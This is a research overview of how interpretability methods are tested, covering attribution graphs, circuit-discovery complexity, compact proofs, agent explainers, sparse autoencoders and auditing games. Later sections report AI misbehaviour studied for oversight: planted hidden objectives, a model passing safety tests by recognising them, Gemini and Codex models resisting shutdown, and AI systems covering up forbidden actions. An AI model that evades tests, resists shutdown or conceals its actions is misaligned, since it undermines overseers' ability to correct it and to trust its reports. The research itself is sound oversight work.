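Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, report that a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours. Checking that picture can take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates that the work takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. Neither estimate includes the time needed to train the transcoder.

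By their own rough estimate, Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from the graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, each satisfying explanation requires four to eight hours before any checking. Even the successful explanations cover a small fraction of what the model does.

Lindsey and colleagues expect thinking of the right hypothesis will often be harder than testing it. They had assumed the model picks a rhyme only when it reaches the end of a line. The graph instead showed features for candidate rhymes, such as "rabbit" and "habit", before the line began. A test of their original idea could have shown it was wrong without suggesting what to try next.

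### Measuring what the graphs leave out

A transcoder imitates the MLPs imperfectly. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLPs of a small 18-layer model with their largest transcoder for it. The most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of the test prompts, from which they had excluded the easiest. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add error nodes, which supply the difference between the transcoder's output and the MLPs' real output. The output then matches exactly, but nobody can interpret an error node or trace it back to anything earlier.

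Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Completeness is the share of the inputs to the graph's nodes that comes from features and prompt tokens instead of errors, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output. Replacement is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt.

Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and that feature gets 80% of its own input from the word "Dallas" and 20% from another error node. Completeness is 0.8, but replacement is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. One real graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. An alternative design, with a separate transcoder for each layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37 on the same prompt, probably because its chains of features are longer and error nodes supply part of the input at each link.

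A full graph can have millions of connections, so researchers prune it. On a prompt about an acronym, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. The diagrams in the papers are simpler still. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score these diagrams, because the diagrams omit necessary but dull parts, such as features for "this is a math problem", so readers have no measure of how much a published diagram covers.

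The scores also don't cover how the model computes where each attention head attends. The graphs treat this as fixed and show only what information each head moves. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer to the option labelled B but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Completeness could still be perfect, because the graph never included that step.

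A transcoder may also produce the right activations by a different mechanism from the model's. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the real model and compared the effects on other features with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is fairly good. They also made identical changes to the real model and the version with the transcoder. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

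### Problems that computers can't solve quickly

Automated searches could save some of this labour, but an exhaustive search is infeasible. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In each layer, a path can go through any one head or skip them all, and then go through the MLP or skip it, which gives 13 × 2 = 26 options. Twelve layers therefore give 26¹², or about 95 quadrillion, paths, without counting token positions. Each further layer multiplies the number by 26.

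In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) investigated when a clever algorithm can avoid trying every possibility. They studied networks made only of MLP layers, treating each neuron as a separate component. The table shows some of their results for explaining a network's behaviour on particular inputs.

| Problem | Difficulty |
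|---|---|
| Find at most k neurons that reproduce the output on their own | NP-complete |
| Find at most k neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete |
| Find at most k neurons that switch the output when patched | NP-complete |
| Find at most k neurons that include one from every sufficient circuit | NP-hard |
| Find neurons that fire on one set of inputs and not on another | Polynomial |
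| Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron it cannot do without | Polynomial |

"Polynomial" means the time needed grows manageably with the size of the network. For NP-complete and NP-hard problems, nobody knows a method that avoids exponential growth in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. For example, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten neurons from a thousand. Adolfi and colleagues show that the difficulty remains even in shallow networks.

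Settling for an approximate answer doesn't generally help either. For the hard problems in the table, no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or get as close to the smallest size as the user likes. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out three kinds of algorithm that are allowed to fail occasionally. (All these results rest on standard assumptions like the one about NP-complete problems.)

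The last problem in the table is easy because its requirements are much weaker. It can be solved by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes. If a network has 1,000 neurons and the output first changes at the 301st removal, the 700 neurons left just before that removal form a sufficient circuit, and the 301st neuron removed is necessary to it. The other 699 may or may not be necessary. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal, and argue that ACDC, which also removes one part at a time, is well suited to finding such circuits. That would help to explain why automated methods often return circuits with superfluous parts.

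Researchers can also translate the NP-complete problems into logic problems that existing solvers often handle well in practice, despite the worst case. This works only when the circuit has to match the network on particular inputs. Finding a small circuit that matches it on *every* possible input belongs to a harder class of problems, for which such a translation probably doesn't exist. It may therefore be feasible to find a circuit that passes on a thousand prompts, but not to guarantee a match on all possible prompts.

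These theorems concern the worst case over all networks, so trained networks might be easier to search. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it.

### Deciding what the variables are

Another part of the work is deciding what the words in a hypothesis mean, and faster computers wouldn't help with that. In the 2026 post *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, David Reber takes an example from epidemiology. The question "does obesity cause death?" has no definite answer until somebody specifies how a person's weight would change, over what period and by what means, because each version is a different causal question. Reber sees the same problem in a claim such as "this attention head causes the model to be truthful".

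The clinic would face this problem if it looked for a variable called "urgency", which could mean that the patient is in danger, that a doctor should reply today, or that the message sounds distressed. "I'm terrified, my tablets run out tomorrow" might count as urgent under the last two definitions but not the first. Two teams could run interchange interventions correctly and still reach opposite conclusions because they had labelled the messages differently.

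Reber wants researchers to publish how they label their data, and suggests that they define each variable in ordinary language and have a language model apply the definition to every text. This makes the labelling reproducible, although researchers still have to choose the definitions. It also takes work, as an earlier project by Reber and colleagues shows. They used a language model to rewrite texts so that only one attribute changed, but the rewriting introduced biases. To correct for these, they had to rewrite each text twice, and the correction became the subject of a whole paper.

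This seems right about "truthfulness" and "sentiment", but the problem is much smaller when a task has an exact definition, such as finding the largest of four numbers.

### Proofs as a measure of understanding

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured the trade-off between effort and certainty in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

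The mechanism is simple. The head attends to larger numbers much more than to smaller ones (each number gets about 3.4 times the attention of the number one below it) and copies what it attends to. Gross and colleagues used this account to prove statements of the form

accuracy over all possible inputs ≥ b

Each proof combines a program that calculates a number b from the model's weights with a mathematical argument that b never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of a proof is the number of arithmetic operations the program needs.

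The simplest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, without using the mechanism. This gives the exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of computation.

A shorter proof uses the model's structure. To establish that the model is right on (5, 9, 20, 12), the program only needs to check simpler sequences with the same largest number and the same last number, such as (5, 5, 20, 12) and (9, 9, 20, 12). Attention mixes the contributions of the four numbers, so if no single distractor can make the model answer wrongly, a combination of them can't either. The program therefore only has to consider sequences with at most three different numbers.

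The shortest proofs also use the rest of the account. Since attention depends mainly on the size of each number, Gross and colleagues group all the numbers well below the largest and check only the worst case. They assume the worst case for every part of the model that the account doesn't explain, too.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
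| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, ignoring that some components barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it proves is fewer than five percentage points lower. The last two rows show the value of understanding the model when the amount of computation is fixed, because knowing which components barely vary doubles the proved accuracy. Gross and colleagues also found that the shortest proofs gave higher bounds for models whose attention scores depended more purely on the size of the number, which is consistent with the mechanistic account. They could not shorten the part of the proof covering the copying step much, and this was also the step they understood least.

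A good explanation can still give a low bound. Suppose the right answer leads by 0.8, and ten unexplained terms can each change the lead by up to 0.1. If their signs are random, they typically change it by about 0.3 in total, and the model is right. But researchers who don't know the signs have to allow for a change of 1.0, so they can't prove that the model is right. In the real models, approximating three matrices separately and assuming that the small errors combine in the worst way made the bound useless. Gross and colleagues see this as a key obstacle, and suggest that future work might estimate what typically happens instead of allowing for the worst case.

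Researchers have since applied the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies it to networks that combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as two rotations of a solid. Its new explanation gave shorter proofs and tighter bounds than earlier ones, so compact proofs can help researchers choose between competing explanations. *Modular addition without black-boxes* includes a formal proof for the MLP, which the earlier account of modular addition had left unexplained. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading causal explanations from any source, because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. But the networks studied so far are all small, and their tasks can be defined exactly. A proof about a chatbot would need a formal definition of a good answer and a way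 to stop errors from growing over dozens of layers.

### Testing less, or training for the test

Researchers can reduce the work by testing only part of an account. Reber, Garbacea and Veitch designed their taxonomy of claims, described earlier, for this purpose. Ameisen and colleagues likewise test "snippets" of an attribution graph, such as the claim that one group of features activates another, which then makes a certain word more likely. The California experiment tested one snippet of the Dallas graph.

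A successful test of one part of a graph is little evidence about the rest. The Dallas graph also contains a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses Texas, so the two-step mechanism is only part of how the model answers. The tests were also lenient, because Ameisen and colleagues usually tried an intervention at several layers, kept the layer with the largest effect, and checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction.

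Another option is to train the network to pass the test, as Gupta and colleagues did with interchange interventions for the InterpBench models. This guarantees a good match with the chosen algorithm, but it changes the network, so the method can't explain a model already in use.

Training the explanation instead leaves the model unchanged. DAS already does this when it learns a rotation, and Ameisen and colleagues hope to train transcoders directly to respond to interventions as the real model does. But once an explanation is trained on a test, its score on that test is no longer an independent check, as happened with Matryoshka attribution's record score on the circuit leaderboard. Anyone who trains on one test should report results on a different one.

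### Agents that explain circuits

AI agents could do much of the work of forming and testing hypotheses. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, from June 2026, tests this on 84 InterpBench circuits with 163 components. The agent is given the components that belong to the circuit and a few inputs and outputs, but not the task. It examines each component, proposes a role for it, then designs and codes an experiment to test the proposal. If the experiment refutes the proposal, the agent tries again, with at most three attempts in total.

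Finally, it gives each component one of five labels, describes its role in a sentence and states what the whole circuit does. In the "x"-counting model described earlier, for instance, it should label the MLP "indicator" and the attention head "aggregator".

| Model running the agent | Correct labels | Description quality (0 to 1) | Correct task | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
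| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The labels are easier to get right than they seem, since answering "mapper" every time would be correct for 44% of components. Two language models graded the descriptions and the tasks, and the lower grade counted. Their grades agreed well with human judges' grades on a sample.

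The three strongest models nearly always proposed roles that fitted their observations, but they made more mistakes when testing those roles. In one case, an agent claimed that a component detects spam by combining information from earlier words, but its planned experiment didn't test whether the component used earlier words. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but nearly half of its code failed, often because of ordinary programming errors. Newer models may well make fewer such errors.

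An agent can also give the right answer without testing anything. The researchers gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without imposing their procedure. With the same underlying model, it identified the task as often as their own agent did, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it only observed activations, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

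Results on artificial circuits may not carry over to ordinary models. The researchers also tried the agent on a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly and GPT-5.4 described six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best descriptions on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong. It often mistook signals that accompany the answer for causes of it.

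Grading an explanation is even harder when the circuit wasn't built by researchers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on explaining the components of six circuits that people had already analysed, including IOI. The agent ran about 14 experiments or other tool calls per component, and GPT-5 judged whether its explanations matched the published ones. It did fairly well, but no better overall than the same model did when given a fixed set of results in a single request.

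Haklay and colleagues then found two reasons to distrust the comparison. First, some published answers were doubtful, so an agent could lose marks for a correct discovery. Researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary texts it gave that token the most attention only 42% of the time. Second, an agent could gain marks by remembering a paper. Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to have memorised at least one of the published analyses, and could guess others from superficial clues.

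One proposed test needs no published answer. If an agent says that two components do the same job, researchers can check whether the components are interchangeable in the model. This catches components that the agent has wrongly grouped together, but it would probably miss a wrong description of a group whose members do the same job.

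## Judging a tool by whether it helps with a task

A full mechanistic account can take hours for a single prompt, and many people who use interpretability tools don't need one. The clinic may only want its engineers to discover that the model relies on the phone signature. To test a tool, the clinic could ask some engineers to use it to look for problems in the model and others to look without it. The second group should have the best simple method available, such as rewording messages and running the model again. If they discover the reliance on the signature just as often, the tool doesn't help with this task, even if its explanations are faithful.

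In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three levels of evaluation:

- Application-grounded: experts use the explanations in their real work, as when the clinic's doctors sort patients' messages.
- Human-grounded: ordinary people do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's answer to an altered message.
- Functionally grounded: nobody takes part, and a formal score such as comprehensiveness stands in for usefulness.

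The experiments get cheaper from the first level to the third, but their results become less relevant to real use. Most of the tests described so far belong to the third level, which Doshi-Velez and Kim consider most appropriate for types of methods that have already proved useful to people.

Researchers sometimes accept an explanation because it seems to make sense, without formally testing it. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, objects that this treats a hypothesis as a conclusion. It also favours tools that explain simple mechanisms, because people recognise those easily, and it lets researchers show only their best examples. In a 2023 experiment, Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans (hidden triggers that cause wrong answers) in an image classifier. People then tried to identify each trigger in a multiple-choice test, using images generated by nine interpretability tools. Even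 with the better tools, they were right less than half the time on average.

### The most an explanation could add

A disappointing result on a task may mean that the tool is poor, or that no tool could have helped much. Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, proposes a way to find out in advance. Researchers first specify the task as a decision problem with five parts: the possible states of the world, the actions available, the information the person sees, a rule for scoring each action, and the true probabilities that connect the information to the states. They can then calculate

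value of information = best expected score with the information − best expected score from the base rate alone

In Hullman's example, an auditor has to decide whether a model's training data included toxic comments. The auditor sees one sentence written by the model, flags the model or doesn't, and scores a point for each correct decision. If half the models were trained on toxic comments, an auditor who doesn't see the sentence can expect to be right at most 50% of the time. Suppose the models trained on toxic comments write an insult in 30% of their sentences and the others in 10%. The best rule is then to flag a model when its sentence contains an insult. This rule is right for 30% of the first group and 90% of the second, or 60% overall, so seeing the sentence can raise expected accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. A tool that raised people's accuracy from 52% to 58% would have achieved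 most of the possible improvement.

Now suppose 90% of the models are toxic. An auditor who flags every model is right 90% of the time. When a sentence contains no insult, the model still has an 87.5% chance of being toxic, so the best auditor flags the model anyway. The sentence therefore doesn't improve the auditor's accuracy, and a study that used these models would make any method of explaining the sentence look useless.

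Hullman argues that changing the explanation method doesn't change this upper limit, because an explanation only reworks information that an ideal decision-maker already has. This clearly holds for a tool that highlights words in the sentence according to a fixed rule. The argument is harder to apply when the tool reads activations and the question is about the model itself. Two models can write the same sentence with different activations, so an SAE might reveal a difference that isn't visible in the text. Researchers would then have to include the activations in the information and recalculate the limit, which is difficult for a real model because nobody knows the true probabilities.

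The same framework helps identify a common mistake in user studies, giving participants one scoring rule and grading them by another. Suppose researchers tell participants that missing a toxic model is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Participants should then flag any model with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being toxic. If the researchers later report plain accuracy, these sensible decisions will look like errors. Hullman also suggests asking participants how likely they think the model is to be toxic. Their answers would show whether they learned nothing from the explanation or learned something but didn't use it.

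### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have been tested most thoroughly in this way. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They chose the task because they thought it favoured SAEs. An ordinary linear probe uses every dimension of the activation, so it might pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe restricted to a few meaningful SAE features should be less likely to do so, and therefore work better on unfamiliar prompts.

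They used about 4,000 training prompts and tested the probes on Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, and the correct label was still "harmful" if the jailbreak worked. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, for example because they asked how many words a dangerous request contained. The main test used 3,850 prompts from different sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training prompts.

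The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. About 20 features could, and also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe that read the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

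SAEs did help in one way, by revealing accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets. Smith and colleagues removed these differences before the comparison. They note that this was slightly unfair to the SAEs, since the linear probe might otherwise have learned the same accidental patterns. They also think they could have found the differences by other means, given more time.

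*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) broadens the comparison to many datasets. SAE probes sometimes beat the baselines on individual datasets. But adding them to a collection of baselines didn't consistently improve the collection's overall performance, as it should have if SAEs offered something the other methods lacked. Simple methods also performed similarly to SAEs at finding accidental patterns and low-quality data, two tasks on which SAEs had initially looked promising.

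SAEs were also not competitive with other methods on either of the two tasks in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which used Gemma 2 models. The first task is to detect whether a text contains a concept. The second is to steer the model, which means making it write about the concept while still following the user's instructions in fluent English. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. One of the best detection methods used a direction computed by subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

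SAE features may still be useful for steering despite the steering result. That result may be partly due to how researchers choose a feature, since its description often leaves out its effect on the output. Prompting also can't always replace steering, because a user can tell a model to ignore its instructions. But anyone who proposes an SAE for one of these tasks now has to show that it works better than a method that takes a few minutes to set up.

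Google DeepMind's researchers cite an exception, a study in which SAEs made better classifiers for personal information, though not when the text was all in English. Overall, they think SAEs are good for discovering things nobody was looking for. Researchers who already know what they want to detect do better to collect examples of it and train a probe.

### Auditing games

An auditing game tests discovery directly. One group trains a model to have a hidden objective, and another tries to find it without being told what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), with a model that had learned to exploit invented flaws in the reward models that developers use to score answers in training. One flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate even where it didn't belong.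 Three of the four teams found the objective, using SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team failed; it could prompt the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

The game is much closer to what people want from interpretability than a reconstruction score is, and it has a correct answer. But it didn't isolate the value of SAEs, because the successful teams also had the training data, which included a small fraction of obviously suspicious documents. Google DeepMind's researchers say some solutions therefore amounted to an elaborate search by meaning, and they doubt this would work on a model whose objective nobody had planted.

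*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned the game into a benchmark of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. Asking a model directly doesn't reveal its behaviour. An AI agent investigates each model with tools the researchers provide, so they can change the tools while keeping the investigator the same.

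The most effective tools used other language models to write a wide range of prompts for the model under investigation. These tools don't need access to the model's activations, so they are a strong baseline for tools that do. Success also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the behaviour into the models. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against confessing made audits harder. No one knows which of these models a naturally misaligned model would resemble, so the scores are more useful for comparing tools than for predicting how often an audit will succeed.

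Tools that read activations have since done better on some audits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written explanations, beat the baselines on an automated auditing benchmark. Some of these agents had no access to the training data, so they can't have succeeded by searching it for suspicious documents. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original model, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours from the weights. This method requires a copy of the original model.

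### The pragmatic programme

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues made a general case for this approach in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their team had given up fully reverse-engineering models as its main goal. They had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress by how accurately and sparsely an SAE reconstructed activations. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but they couldn't work out what a smaller error meant for anything they wanted to do. They learned far more once they tried SAEs on tasks.

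They recommend starting from a real goal, which they call a North Star, such as being able to test whether future models are safe. Researchers usually can't study that goal directly, so they choose a proxy task on a current model. Success on a good proxy would convince them that they had made progress towards the goal. But even a good proxy can mislead them if they optimise for it too hard. For example, a lie detector that only flags a model when it writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every strategic deception.

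Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders didn't improve on it.

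Such cases led Google DeepMind to a rule it calls method minimalism, under which researchers first try prompting, reading the chain of thought, probing and steering, and build something more complicated only when these fail. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in an environment where it could disable a script that would shut it down. It sometimes did so even after being asked to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or shutting down came first. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always allowed it, so they did not investigate further.

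Google DeepMind's researchers give themselves about two weeks to explore a promising area freely, then look for a task that can test what they think they have found. In one project, researchers compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from. The biggest differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to check its work. They guessed that the base model could already do this but didn't do it at the right times. To test this, they had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when to go back. This combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

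Jack Lindsey, who leads similar work at Anthropic, puts less weight on tasks during the research. His team spent a month or two exploring what a chatbot's "assistant" character consists of before finding a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. They asked only afterwards whether strengthening that direction would make the model harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind's researchers think starting with a task might have prevented the discovery, though they note that Lindsey's team has unusual research judgement and early access to new models.

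A reader of the essay objected that nobody could have foreseen the uses of Newton's mechanics before Newton worked it out, so demanding practical results may discourage the most important research. Google DeepMind's researchers concede that this might be true and want part of the field to pursue basic science. They disagree about how large that part should be, because they believe most interpretability researchers already favour curiosity-driven work.

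### Whether success on a proxy generalises

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it depends on something that also matters outside the proxy. Several explanations of what a tool has found may fit the proxy results equally well, but some may fail on the real goal. Unless researchers rule those out, they won't know when the tool will stop working. For instance, some edits to a model's knowledge no longer work when a user rewords the question, and steering vectors can have the wrong strength on unfamiliar prompts.

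In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment, the rise in blackmail from 0% to 8% might mean that the model behaves worse when it doesn't think it is being tested. But the steering vector might also contain something related to misbehaviour and have caused the blackmail directly. Google DeepMind's researchers raise this possibility but don't think it is what happened. They also mention that several other vectors stopped the model from writing about being tested without leading it to blackmail anyone, so success on that narrower task didn't show how the model would behave.

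Joshi and colleagues also argue that SAE probes fail on unfamiliar data because of a lack of identification, meaning that the training data didn't determine which features should generalise. This explains less than it seems to, because the ordinary linear probe in the harmful-intent experiment learned from the same prompts and worked almost perfectly on new jailbreaks, though nobody had established what it had identified either. A test on unfamiliar data distinguished the two probes without a theory of what each one represented.

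The pragmatists' best answer is that a sufficiently varied test rules out the rival explanations that would matter to the task, and the others don't need to be ruled out. Google DeepMind also advises researchers to keep looking for ways a proxy could diverge from the goal, and accepts an experimental prediction as a proxy task. For example, if a single direction controls refusal, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests. Under this broader definition, many of the causal tests in earlier sections would count as proxy tasks.

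Judging a tool by whether it helps with a task is weakest when researchers can't sample the cases they care about. They can test a probe for harmful intent on today's jailbreaks, but not on a future model that has learned to hide its intentions. Google DeepMind's researchers accept that current models are imperfect proxies, and suggest waiting when the available proxies are very poor. That is reasonable for a research team, but a company deciding whether to release a model can't always wait.

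### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it has turned to work that should affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new research that describes models' thinking at different levels of abstraction.

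One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to monitor models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. More of a model's reasoning may therefore never appear in the text, so Anthropic wants monitors that read activations directly.

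This partly changes the argument for method minimalism. In the shutdown investigation, researchers could stop after reading the chain of thought because it contained the explanation. As chains of thought become less likely to do so, simple text-based methods will fail more often and tools that read activations will become more useful. But the new monitors will be harder to evaluate. If a model never writes down a harmful plan, researchers have no text to check a monitor's warning against, so they have to rely on planted behaviours or on whether the warning predicts what the model does next.

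Lindsey's other main reason is the need to investigate incidents. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Developers want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time, or which features of the situation led it to act as it did, and they have to explain this to the public. These practical tasks require causal explanations, so a pragmatic programme can still end up needing the stricter tests.

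### Which uses need strict causal evidence

Even Joshi and colleagues ask for different evidence for different uses. A linear classifier still works if a tool has mixed the model's concepts in a reversible linear way, because the classifier can undo the mixing. Steering requires only finding the group of dimensions that holds the concept, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires separating it from everything else. The table extends this idea to the uses discussed here.

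| Use | What to test | Causal evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging harmful prompts | Accuracy on unfamiliar prompts, compared with a linear probe | None |
| Finding problems to investigate | Whether people find more real problems with the tool than without it | None for the tool, but each suspected cause needs its own test |
| Steering a model | The intended effect and side effects, compared with prompting | That the intervention changes the behaviour, but not how |
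| Removing knowledge or a shortcut | Whether the model can still use it by another route | Strict, including tests for back-up mechanisms |
| Explaining an incident | Whether changing the proposed cause prevents the behaviour, and whether other causes fit equally well | Strict |

A claim that something has been removed from a model needs strict evidence, because the model can pass the obvious test and still retain it. Shone and Dunlap examined models after "unlearning", which was training meant to make them forget hazardous information about cybersecurity. The models scored lower on questions about it, but most of the unlearning methods tested seemed to have hidden the knowledge instead of deleting it. A company that only wanted the model to stop answering such questions might accept this, but it would be a serious failure if the company planned to publish the weights, because other people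 could then try to recover the knowledge.

Researchers can sometimes explain an incident without looking inside the model. Changing Gemini's instructions about shutdown was an intervention, and it showed that the original wording contributed to the behaviour. It was weaker evidence that confusion was the whole cause, because a model with a slight preference for finishing its work might also have obeyed a firmer order. Palisade, an AI safety research organisation, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation for Gemini may not apply to other models.
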